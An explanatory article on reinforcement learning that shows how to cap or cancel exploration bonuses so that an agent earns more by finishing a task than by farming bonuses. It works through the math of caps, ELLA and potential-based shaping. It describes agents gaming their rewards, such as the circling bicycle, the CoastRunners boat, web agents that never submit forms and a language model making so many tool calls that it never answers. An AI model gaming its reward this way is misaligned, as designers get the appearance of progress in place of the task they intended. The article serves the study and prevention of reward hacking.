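# Limiting exploration rewards so that an agent earns more by completing the task than by exploring

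## Why agents are paid to explore, and how the payments get farmed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The designer writes a rule that assigns a numerical reward to whatever happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total. Often the reward for completing the task (the task reward) comes too rarely for the program to learn from it, so designers add smaller rewards for exploring or for getting part of the way. These can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable, but if they can add up to more than the task reward, the program may learn to collect them and never finish.

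### Agents, policies and returns

An *agent* is a program that acts on an *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the *state*), chooses an action, and gets a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent's *policy* is the rule that sets the probability of each action in a given state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, lasting until the task ends or time runs out.

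Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, first just to balance and then to reach a goal. Randløv describes the balancing task in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. The state consists of the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. Each of the agent's nine actions combines a torque on the handlebars with a shift of the rider's weight. The reward is −1 if the bicycle has fallen and 0 otherwise. To solve the task, the agent must balance for 1,000 seconds, long enough to ride 2.8 kilometres.

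Rewards arrive at different times, so the algorithm needs a way to add them up. The *return* is that sum. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the return after step *t* as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where each *R* is the reward at one step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Randløv used γ = 0.99 for the bicycle. At that setting a reward loses 1% of its value per step, and a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps further off counts for about 0.37. With γ = 1 nothing shrinks and the return is a plain sum.

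The same vocabulary applies to language models, the subject of Yang and colleagues' survey. The model is the policy, each token it produces (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a complete response is an episode. In this setting γ is commonly 1, because responses have a finite length.

The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all rewards. A policy that earns 5 from fifty small rewards therefore ranks above one that earns 1 by finishing the task, whatever the designer meant the small rewards to encourage.

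### Why random behaviour rarely finds a sparse reward

For many tasks, the most faithful reward gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often *sparse* in this way. Sparse rewards can be hard to learn from, so designers often replace them with *dense* rewards, which the agent earns along the way.

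An untrained agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it starts by acting more or less at random. This covers ground very slowly because the agent often retraces its steps. Suppose a robot starts at the closed end of a corridor 50 steps long, with the task reward at the far end. It steps forward or back with equal probability, except at the closed end, where it can only go forward. Walking straight to the reward would take 50 steps, but moving at random takes 2,500 on average, the square of the distance. If an episode lasts 100 steps, the robot reaches the reward in fewer than one episode in a million. Branching makes success even less likely. If each step offers four actions and only one sequence of 20 succeeds, a random agent finds it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts.

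The agent learns nothing from failed episodes here. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, estimate how to change the policy by weighting each action the agent took by the return that followed. In their basic form, if every return is 0, the policy doesn't change. Algorithms that estimate the value of each action have the same problem, because estimates that start at 0 stay at 0 if the agent never receives a reward.

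Rare rewards are a different problem from delayed ones, although sparse rewards often involve both. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains delay with an agent that turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and gets a penalty when the bicycle falls over. The agent has to work out from that single number which turns contributed to the fall and which helped. This is difficult, but possible with enough attempts. Randløv's other example is the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro trained to near-expert strength over more than a million games. The reward comes at the end of each game, but every game has a winner, so even bad play produces something to learn from.

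Balancing a bicycle is like backgammon in this respect, because a beginner falls constantly and each fall provides information. Randløv reports that the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres, and that agents needed about 500 attempts on average before they could stay up for the full 1,000 seconds. But a reward for reaching a distant goal would stay at zero through all of those early rides, because an agent that falls within 7 metres will never get there by accident.

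### Bonuses for exploring

An *exploration bonus* is a reward that the designer adds to the task reward during training when the agent shows exploratory or intermediate behaviour. If the task reward at some step is *R* and the bonus is *B*, the algorithm trains on *R* + *B*. *Reward shaping* is the general name for adding extra rewards to speed up learning.

Some exploration bonuses reward novelty, such as a state the agent has seldom visited or an observation it predicted badly. An agent rewarded for bad predictions can keep earning the bonus by watching random noise on a television screen, because the noise never becomes predictable. Other bonuses reward steps the designer believes lead to the goal, such as a metre of progress or an open door.

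Suppose the robot in the corridor earns a bonus of 0.01 each time it gets further along than it has before in that episode. The first step forward now earns a reward. After some episodes, the algorithm has evidence that forward steps tend to earn more than backward ones, so the policy starts to favor them. The robot then spends more time further down the corridor, where it can earn more bonuses, and the preference for forward steps grows. Eventually the robot reaches the far door and receives the task reward, and the algorithm can then learn from that reward too.

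*Farming* is collecting exploration bonuses in place of completing the task. It is one form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the reward as written while failing at what the designer wanted. Some reward hacking corrupts the measurement, as when a cleaning robot covers its own camera because its reward falls whenever it sees dirt. A farming agent leaves the measurement intact and does exactly what the bonus rewards, but it keeps repeating behaviour that the designer would have been glad to see once or twice. Bonuses are also meant to be easier to find than the task reward, so by the time the agent first completes the task, if it ever does, it may have had thousands of episodes of practice at collecting them.

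### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem when they moved from teaching an agent to balance a bicycle to teaching it to ride towards a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

The agent could earn rewards by circling because moving away from the goal carried no penalty. Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained, and the goal lies outside the circle. Over one lap of radius *r*, the bicycle gets 2*r* closer to the goal on one half of the circle and 2*r* further away on the other. Each lap therefore yields between 40 and 100 metres of rewarded progress, although the bicycle ends up where it began. At the balancing task's speed of 2.8 metres per second, this comes to about 890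 metres of rewarded progress every 1,000 seconds, whatever the radius. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that a bicycle is very stable on circles of a certain radius, so the agent that circled was unlikely to fall.

If the agent had lost as much reward for riding away as it gained for riding closer, its total bonus for each lap would have been zero. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that don't cancel in this way. They used the term "potential-based" for bonuses that do.

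*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a second case, in which the company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

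The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. The human players had the same scoring rule, but as OpenAI remarked, the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course. The agent had no such aim because it was guided only by the score.

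DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best available policy from racing to circling. This seems right about the effect, and it matters for the remedy because more training on the same score would only have made the agent better at circling. But "shaping reward" suggests a reward added to another reward for winning, and OpenAI's account mentions no reward for winning. The points for intermediate steps replaced the task reward. The bicycle is a clearer example of a bonus that competes with a goal.

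The loopholes differ too. In the bicycle task, the designers had left out a penalty, while in the boat race, the lagoon's targets reappeared after being hit. If each target had given points only once per race, the lagoon would have had none left after three hits, and the boat would have had to move on to score again.

### A house with five rooms

Suppose a robot has 100 steps in a house with five rooms, all of which open off the hall where it starts. Finishing a task somewhere in the house earns a reward of 1. To get the robot to look around, the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for entering a room. The discount factor is 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards.

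Suppose first that the robot earns a reward every time it enters a room, even one it has already visited. It can step back and forth between the hall and a single room, entering once every two steps. Over 100 steps, it makes 50 entries and earns a return of 5.0, five times the task reward.

The robot could farm the doorway before finishing the task, but it loses 0.05 in entry rewards for each step away from the doorway. Suppose the task takes 30 steps and the robot earns no entry rewards during them. If it farms for 70 steps and then does the task, it earns 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, which is less than the 5.0 it would get by ignoring the task. The break-even point is 20 steps. A shorter task is worth doing only in addition to the farming. A longer task isn't worth doing, so the robot may ignore it even if it knows how to complete it.

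Now suppose the robot still earns 0.1 for entering a room, but only the first time it enters each one. This is a *once-only bonus*. The five rooms yield at most 0.5 in total, however the robot spends its 100 steps. A robot that tours the whole house and ignores the task earns 0.5, while one that finishes the task earns at least 1.

| What pays 0.1 | Most the robot can earn from entries in 100 steps | Task reward |
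|---|---|---|
| Every entry to a room | 5.0 | 1 |
| First entry to each room | 0.5 | 1 |

After CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many similar games in the hope that a common-sense reward would carry over. All three are ways to find a better source of reward than the game's points. Other researchers have kept the designer's bonuses but changed the rules for awarding them, in four main ways. The designer can cap the total bonus in an episode below the task reward. The designer can also arrange the bonuses so that their total along any path depends only on where the path starts and ends. A third option is to let the bonuses run out during training, leaving only the task reward. The fourth is a *gated bonus*, which the agent receives only if the episode also earns task reward.

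## Keeping the total bonus below the task reward

A *cap* is an upper limit on the total exploration bonus an agent can earn in one episode. If the cap is lower than the reward for finishing the task, an agent that collects every bonus but never finishes earns less than one that just finishes. Farming bonuses then can't be the best policy, and the designer can check this with simple arithmetic before training.

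The main advantage of a cap is that the designer doesn't have to foresee how the agent will farm the bonus. A penalty for riding away from the goal would have stopped the bicycle from circling, and single-use targets would have stopped the boat from hitting the same targets repeatedly in the lagoon, but each fix closes only one known loophole. To set a cap, the designer needs to know only the largest total bonus the rule can produce. The agent can't earn more than that, whether it circles, opens and closes a door, or does something nobody has thought of.

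A capped agent also keeps its bonuses when an episode fails, as nearly all do early in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models by reinforcement learning, describes web agents that earned a reward for each step and kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Withholding those rewards until the agent succeeds leaves an agent that always fails with no reward to learn from. Under a cap, the agent would still earn something for the first few fields, but never enough to make endless typing worthwhile.

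### The cap inequality

Suppose the agent can finish the task at step *t* and earn the task reward *R*. Seen from the start of the episode, that reward is worth $\gamma^t R$. Write $B_{\text{finish}}$ for the discounted total of the bonuses the agent collects in an episode that it finishes, and $B_{\text{farm}}$ for the most it could collect by not finishing. Finishing earns more if

$$\gamma^t R + B_{\text{finish}} > B_{\text{farm}}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad B_{\text{farm}} - B_{\text{finish}} < \gamma^t R.$$

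An agent that finishes the task forgoes a bonus of $B_{\text{farm}} - B_{\text{finish}}$, so finishing is better when this amount is smaller than the discounted task reward.

A designer rarely knows how much bonus a trained agent will forgo. But suppose that the bonuses in an episode never add up to more than *C*, that no bonus is negative, and that the agent can finish by step *T* at the latest. Then $B_{\text{farm}}$ is at most *C*, $B_{\text{finish}}$ is at least 0, and finishing is worth at least $\gamma^T R$. The agent forgoes at most *C*, so finishing always earns more if

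$$C < \gamma^T R.$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst case, in which an agent gives up every bonus to finish the task and finishes at the last possible step. Many tasks don't involve this worst case. In the 50-step corridor, the robot earned 0.01 for each new step forward, and every step lay on the way to the door. A robot that reaches the door has already collected all the bonuses, so it gives up none by finishing. Finishing would still be its best option if each step earned 10 instead of 0.01.

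The agent gives up much more task reward when the bonuses and the task compete for the same time or space. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team rewarded a language model for calling a code interpreter while it solved problems. Without this reward, the model stopped using code after running into errors and went back to reasoning in text. The reward taught it to use the interpreter, but it later made so many calls, each earning some bonus, that it ran out of room to submit a final answer, and its accuracy fell.

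*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a bonus that violates the assumption that no bonus is negative. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square for a task reward of up to 1. It also has three artificial "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's dissatisfaction is the sum of their squares, which starts at 0.75. The agent earns a bonus equal to any fall in this sum and loses an amount equal to any rise. Since the sum can't go below 0, the total bonus can't exceed 0.75.

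Metoyer proved that an episode that doesn't solve the task can return at most 0.75. If some route to the goal returns more than that, every optimal policy reaches the goal. But the needs grow at every step, so an agent can lose bonus on its way there. Metoyer computed the returns on 200 layouts. The shortest route returned at least 0.989 on every layout at all but the fastest growth rate. At the fastest rate, where each need grows by 1/20 per step, it returned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts. Finishing was still the best choice on those layouts, but to show this Metoyer had to include routes on which the agent drops the key and picks it up again. If a bonus can turn negative, comparing *C* with the task reward isn't enough, and a designer has to compare the returns of whole routes. Even when finishing is the best policy, a learning algorithm may fail to find it.

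### The five-room house with discounting

In the house with five rooms, the one-time bonuses of 0.1 per room totaled at most 0.5 with γ = 1, which is below the task reward of 1. If γ is 0.99 and the robot finishes on the last of its 100 steps, the task reward is worth $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.366, so a cap of 0.5 no longer satisfies the inequality.

Discounting reduces the bonuses too, but only slightly, because the robot can collect them early. If it goes in and out of the five rooms from the hall, it enters them at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the bonuses are worth 0.476 in total. If the task takes all 100 steps and doesn't lead through any of the rooms, the robot has to choose between 0.476 for touring the rooms and 0.366 for completing the task, so it earns more by touring. The same is true if the designer takes the bonuses back when the robot completes the task. The problem doesn't arise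 if the robot has time for both and can keep its bonuses, because it then earns them as well as the task reward. Nor does it arise if the robot can finish the task by step 68, because the task reward alone is then worth more than 0.5.

To be safe in every case, the designer has to keep five bonuses below 0.366, so each room must earn the robot less than 0.073. That is a modest reduction from 0.1. Over longer episodes the discount takes away much more:

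| Latest finishing step | Largest safe cap, γ = 0.99 | Largest safe cap, γ = 0.999 | Largest safe cap, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.606 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 1 |

These figures assume a task reward of 1, and the cap on the total bonus must be just below them. At γ = 0.99, the cap must be close to zero if the agent might take 1,000 steps to finish. A designer can raise the cap by using a discount factor closer to 1, by increasing the task reward for late finishes, or by finding evidence that a competent agent finishes much sooner.

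A cap that satisfies the inequality ensures that the best policy finishes the task, but that policy may take a detour first. Suppose each room earns 0.07 and the task takes 30 steps. If the robot goes straight to the task, it earns $0.99^{30}$, or 0.740. If it tours the rooms first, it finishes at step 40 and earns 0.669 for the task plus 0.333 in bonuses, about 1.0 in all. The trained robot will therefore visit all five rooms before doing its job, every time. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route the agent prefers. Ten wasted steps may not matter for a household robot, but where speed is part of the task, the designer needs more than a cap.

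### Limits per step, per behaviour and per episode

The inequality concerns the total over an episode, but designers often limit something else.

Limiting the bonus per step is the weakest option, because it limits the total only in combination with the episode length or the discount factor. An agent that earns a bonus of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps collects 10, which is ten times a task reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bonuses are worth only about 1 in total, but a task reward received at step 1,000 is worth only 0.00004, so the bonuses exceed it by an even larger factor.

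*Reasoning without Regret* (2025) works out what the combination requires for language models that reason in steps. An agent that loops forever and earns *r* at every step has a return of $r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = r/(1-\gamma)$. For reaching the target to be strictly better, the reward must satisfy

$$r < (1-\gamma)(V^* - \varepsilon),$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value at the target and ε is how far from optimal the designer is willing to let the agent be. With γ = 0.99, $V^*$ = 1 and ε = 0, the limit is 0.01 per step. As γ approaches 1 the limit approaches 0, because an endless loop then earns an unlimited amount. With γ = 1, the designer has to limit the length of the episode as well, and a 1,000-step episode with a task reward of 1 leaves room for less than 0.001 per step.

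A limit per behaviour is more useful. The usual form is a once-only bonus, which caps the total at the number of listed behaviours times the bonus for each. Metoyer tested repeatable and once-only bonuses in DoorKey. When agents earned a fixed bonus for every pick-up, including repeats, all 20 training runs ended in farming, with agents picking things up about 297 times per episode and earning about 77 in bonuses in a task worth at most 1. When agents earned the bonus only once per event, all 20 runs solved the task. Metoyer ran the two tests in separate rounds of experiments, so they aren't perfectly matched, but the first group very likely ignored the goal because the bonuses were worth about 77 times the task reward.

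An earlier test of the once-only bonus seemed to show farming in all 10 runs. Metoyer traced this result to the counting rule, which counted an agent as farming if it made more than five pick-ups or door changes per episode. Agents that had failed to learn the task and wandered until time ran out exceeded that threshold, even though they earned nothing for the repeats.

Rewarding the same progress repeatedly, rather than once, can also reduce task completion only slightly. *ViStep-RL* (2026) compares the two methods for agents that carry out long tasks from images, using the same small vision-language model and training budget. One version rewarded all progress so far at every step, so the agent kept receiving rewards for subtasks it had completed earlier. The other rewarded only the change in progress. Agents rewarded for the change completed 25.8% of tasks on the main test set, against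 22.6% for those rewarded repeatedly, and 15.5% against 12.0% on a held-out set. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the main test set runs from 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

Giving each bonus only once sets a usable cap on the total only if the designer can count the behaviours that earn one. A robot that earns a bonus for entering each of five rooms can collect at most five, but an agent that earns one for each new arrangement of the furniture will never run out. The web agents have the same problem if every form field counts as a separate behaviour and the site has thousands of forms.

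The third option is to limit the total directly. The program keeps a running sum of the bonuses in the episode and stops giving them when the sum reaches *C*. This works even if nobody can list the behaviours. However, an agent that has reached the limit gets no bonus for exploring further, so if it reaches the limit through easy bonuses, it has no reason to attempt harder ones.

### ELLA: once-only bonuses that a successful agent repays

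*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) combines a once-only bonus with a limit on its size. Its agents follow written instructions, such as "put the red ball next to the green key", in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. An agent earns task reward only when it has carried out the whole instruction, and it sees only part of its surroundings, so random behaviour rarely succeeds.

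The agent gets bonuses for completing simpler, low-level instructions on the way, such as going to the red ball. Two learned classifiers determine when it earns one. The first, the detector, predicts whether the agent has just completed a given low-level instruction. The second predicts whether the instruction is relevant to the high-level one, and improves during training as the agent finds out which subtasks accompany success. The first time in an episode that the agent completes a relevant low-level instruction, it earns a bonus λ. If it completes several at the same step, it still earns only one λ.

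If the episode succeeds, the agent has to pay the bonuses back. Suppose it finishes at step *N* with a task reward of $r_N$, and let $T_S$ be the set of steps at which it earned bonuses. ELLA replaces the final reward with

$$r'_N = r_N - \sum_{t \in T_S} \gamma^{\,t-N}\lambda.$$

Since *t* is smaller than *N*, the factor $\gamma^{t-N}$ is greater than 1, so the deduction for each bonus is larger than the bonus itself. The difference makes up for discounting. Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 0.25, and the agent earns bonuses at steps 10 and 25 before finishing at step 40. It receives 0.50 in bonuses and loses about 0.63 at step 40. Discounted to the start of the episode, the two amounts are equal, so the return is the same as it would have been without bonuses.

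Mirchandani and colleagues subtract the bonuses from the return when an episode succeeds, but not when it fails. They considered subtracting them after failures too, which would also have preserved the best policies. But every failed episode would then have a return of zero, and the bonuses might no longer speed up learning.

Taking back the bonuses when the agent finishes the task also removes the robot's reason to tour the house before starting work, since the detour would only delay its task reward. But it makes the size of the bonus more important. The agent loses all its bonuses in every successful ELLA episode, which was only the worst case in the general inequality, so λ has to be small enough that the agent never earns more by keeping the bonuses than by finishing.

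### The bound on λ and why it preserves the best policy

Let *H* be the maximum number of steps in an episode, $r_H$ the task reward for finishing at the last of them, and $|G_\ell|$ the number of low-level instructions. The bound is

$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^H r_H}{|G_\ell|}.$$

This is the cap inequality with *C* equal to $\lambda|G_\ell|$, the total from completing every low-level instruction once.

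The argument for policy invariance needs some assumptions. The agent earns task reward only by succeeding. The best policy always succeeds within *H* steps. The same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same result. And the state includes a record of what the agent has done so far in the episode, because the next bonus depends on which ones it has already received. The proof then compares episodes:

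1. In a successful episode, the bonuses and the repayment cancel. The return is $\gamma^N r_N$, the same as without bonuses, so the ranking of successful episodes doesn't change.
2. In a failed episode, the return without bonuses is 0. With them, it is λ times the sum of $\gamma^t$ over the steps in $T_S$. Each instruction earns at most one bonus and each $\gamma^t$ is at most 1, so the return can't exceed $\lambda|G_\ell|$.
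3. A success under the best policy is worth at least $\gamma^H r_H$, since both the discount and BabyAI's task reward shrink as the agent takes longer. The bound on λ makes $\lambda|G_\ell|$ smaller than this, so every failed episode has a lower return than any episode the best policy produces.
4. The episodes with the highest return must therefore be successful ones. By the first step, they are the same episodes that had the highest return before the designer added the bonuses.

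The third assumption matters most in the last step. If luck affects the outcome, each policy succeeds in some episodes and fails in others, so comparing single episodes no longer shows which policy is best.

The bound is conservative because it counts every low-level instruction, although a given room may contain only a few of the objects that the instructions mention. It also allows for a best policy that uses every available step. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that a designer who knows more about the task can replace *H* with a smaller number of steps *M*, or $|G_\ell|$ with the number of available subtasks. If λ is too small for the algorithm to learn from, the designer can multiply the bonus and the task reward by the same constant.

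### What happened in BabyAI

Mirchandani and colleagues added the bonuses to PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm) and trained agents on six kinds of task. They compared ELLA with PPO alone and with LEARN, an earlier method that rewards the agent when its actions so far seem to fit the instruction. They did three training runs, or *seeds*, of each method on each task. Room tasks take place in a single 7 × 7 room, and Maze tasks in two rooms joined by a door.

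| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of ELLA on learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| PutNext-Room | Put one object next to another | Faster |
| PutNext-Maze | The same, across two rooms | Faster, with a larger relative gain |
| Unlock-Maze | Find the key of the right colour and open a locked door | Faster |
| Open&Pick-Maze | Open a door and pick up an object | Faster |
| Combo-Maze | Carry out one of several types of instruction | No gain, no harm |
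| Sequence-Maze | Carry out two instructions in the right order | Marginal gain |

Unlock-Maze shows most clearly how the bonuses help. The agent can't open the door until it holds the matching key, and an agent acting at random rarely gets past that point. With ELLA, the agent earned a bonus for picking up keys, and the relevance classifier soon learned to associate keys of the right colour with opened doors.

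In Combo-Maze, the agent earned bonuses for going to objects. Many of the tasks required little more than that, such as going to a box and picking it up. A bonus can speed up learning only if the agent finds it sooner than the task reward. Here the subtasks were about as hard to find as the task itself, so rewarding them had no benefit.

Sequence-Maze has over 1.5 million possible high-level instructions, compared with 300 to 1,500 in the other environments. The agent rarely saw the same instruction twice, and the relevance classifier never became accurate. ELLA seems to have rewarded subtasks in general rather than the ones each instruction required. With only three seeds, a marginal gain in this task is weak evidence that ELLA helped at all. The larger gains in the other environments are more convincing, although they all come from one family of grid worlds.

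### How large the bonus had to be

In PutNext-Room, Mirchandani and colleagues varied λ and left everything else alone. An episode lasts at most 128 steps and there are 36 low-level instructions. The task reward is $20(1 - 0.9t/128)$ for a finish at step *t*, so it falls from nearly 20 for an immediate success to 2 at the last step. With γ = 0.99, the bound for an agent that may need all 128 steps is

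$$\frac{0.99^{128} \times 2}{36} \approx 0.015,$$

which matches the smallest value they tested. They then recalculated it for a best policy that finishes within 100 steps and within 40. The third column below applies the formula directly, and the values they chose are slightly lower.

| λ tested | Assumption about the best policy | Bound from the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | May take all 128 steps | 0.015 | Little effect on learning speed |
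| 0.05 | Finishes within 100 steps | 0.060 | Faster learning |
| 0.25 | Finishes within 40 steps | 0.267 | Faster learning |
| 3, 5 and 10 | None: deliberately too large | – | Distracted agents, unstable learning |

The inequality predicts the results at the bottom of the table. At λ = 3, seven bonuses are worth more than the largest possible task reward, and at λ = 10, two bonuses equal it. An agent had to give those bonuses back if it succeeded, so it earned more by collecting them and failing.

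The value of λ that was safe without any knowledge of the task had little effect. The main experiments in PutNext used λ = 0.25, about 17 times as much, which is safe only if the best policy finishes within about 40 steps. This is a reasonable assumption in a small room, and a designer can test it by timing a competent agent, but in a new task there may be no competent agent to time.

The larger value also guarantees only that the best policy earns more than exploring does. Measured from the start of the episode, a finish at step 128 is worth 0.55, while three bonuses of 0.25 collected early are worth nearly 0.75. An agent that has only finished at the last moment would therefore earn more by collecting three bonuses and failing. It would have to learn to finish faster before finishing earned more, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. The PutNext-Room agents may not have gone through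 this stage, but if they did, they got past it.

ELLA also needs a detector that works. Mirchandani and colleagues trained theirs on 15,000 positive and negative pairs for each low-level task, and they say the method is less feasible where such examples are costly to collect. Even with a poor detector, finishing the task remains the best policy, because the bound on λ doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy. A mistaken bonus still counts towards the limit of one per instruction, and ELLA still subtracts it from the agent's reward if the agent succeeds. But bonuses for the wrong behaviour may not help the agent discover how to finish. A designer who can't collect thousands of examples per subtask may be better off rewarding a behaviour that the program can detect exactly, such as opening or closing a door.

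### Small caps for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually train with γ = 1, so the inequality reduces to *C* < *R* and no longer depends on the length of the episode. The designer only needs to keep the total bonus below the reward for a correct answer, and several recent designs keep it well below.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests a very simple way to keep the bonus below the task reward. The agent searches for documents to answer a question and earns 1 if its final answer matches the correct one. It also earns a bonus of 0.1, at most once per episode, if the set of passages it retrieved differs from that of every other attempt in the same training batch. An agent that earns the bonus but answers wrongly therefore gets a tenth of what a correct answer earns.

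The bonus brought no clear benefit. The agent trained on the task reward alone showed a somewhat larger gain in the problems it could solve, but the two runs used different amounts of computing, so the comparison is only indicative. The likely reason is that the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem before training, so it hardly needed a bonus to vary them. The cap probably had little to do with the result. There is a stronger case for a bonus when an untrained agent keeps doing the same few things, like the model that stopped using the code interpreter.

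*LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for long searches, explicitly caps the running total of its bonus for tool calls. The agent accumulates 0.005 per call, up to 0.15 after 30 calls, and the program multiplies this total by the accuracy reward. The agent can use those 30 calls to try several ways of phrasing a query, but further calls don't increase the total.

The designer can also bound the total bonus without counting any behaviour. In *Tev* (2026), the agent's return is its reward for success plus a constant λ times a progress score for the state in which the episode ends. An agent that undoes a subtask and completes it again gains nothing, because it ends with the same score, and the total bonus can't exceed λ times the highest possible score. The score also gives no credit for worthless work, such as computing a correct total from a table of wrong facts. The agent keeps its progress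 reward when it fails, so better failures earn more than worse ones. This was necessary for the hardest tasks. In one set of 192 attempts, none earned the reward for success, so the algorithm would have learned nothing from that reward alone.

*Count Counts* (2025), which rewards a language model for reasoning in directions where the outcome is uncertain, limits the bonus in two other ways. The first is to make the bonus grow more slowly as the answer gets longer. If each step adds 1 unit of uncertainty and the designer simply adds up the bonuses, 100 steps earn 100. But the uncertainty of the whole chain is the square root of the summed variances, so a bonus based on it is only 10 for the same 100 steps. Long answers still earn more than short ones, but the model has much less incentive to ramble.

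The second limit applies to the *advantage*, the algorithm's estimate of how much better an attempt did than expected, which determines how strongly the attempt changes the policy. *Count Counts* adds the exploration bonus to the advantage and then clips the result, so that the bonus can't overwhelm the signal from the correct or incorrect answer. This limits the bonus's influence on each update without requiring the designer to know how long an episode will last. But it doesn't cap the total bonus in an episode, so there is no *C* to compare with the task reward, and the proof that finishing is the best policy doesn't apply.

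## Making the bonuses cancel out

A cap keeps exploration bonuses too small to outweigh the task reward. A designer can instead build the bonus so that adding it doesn't change which policies are best for the original task, a property researchers call *policy invariance*. There is then no need to limit its size. The agent gains a bonus for a step in the right direction, loses it if it retreats, and loses any bonus it still has when the episode ends. Every route then yields the same total bonus, so only the task reward makes one policy better than another.

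### The theorem and the telescoping sum

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to build such a bonus. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), its *potential*. An agent that moves from state *s* to state *s′* earns the discounted change in the score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the 50-step corridor, the potential could be 0.01 times the number of steps between the robot and the closed end. With γ = 0.99, the robot's first step forward earns 0.99 × 0.01 − 0, or 0.0099. If it then steps back, it earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.01, or −0.01. That loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.0099 and cancels the first bonus.

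The same thing happens over a path of any length. Over *N* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the episode goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the last term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero and the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions can't change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

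This also holds for each choice along the way. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available to an agent that takes action *a* in state *s*. With the bonuses, it becomes $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the best action does not change.

A loop ends in the state where it began. If it takes *k* steps, its bonuses add up to

$$\gamma^k\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = -(1-\gamma^k)\Phi(s).$$

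This is zero when γ = 1. When γ is below 1 and the potential isn't negative, the agent earns nothing or loses reward by looping. If the potential is negative, the loop earns a positive reward, but the agent is only collecting early what it would have collected anyway. Suppose Φ(*s*) is −1 and the episode ends in a state with potential 0. An agent that ends the episode at once earns 1. An agent that loops first earns $1-\gamma^k$ from the loop and $\gamma^k$ from the ending, which also adds up to 1.

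The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but without it the agent can farm the bonuses again. Suppose the designer uses Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back. It gains 1, then loses 1 a step later, which discounting reduces to a loss of 0.99. Each round trip therefore gains the agent 0.01, and repeating it forever is worth about 0.5.

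### Why no other bonus is safe in every task

Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form may lead to a bad policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

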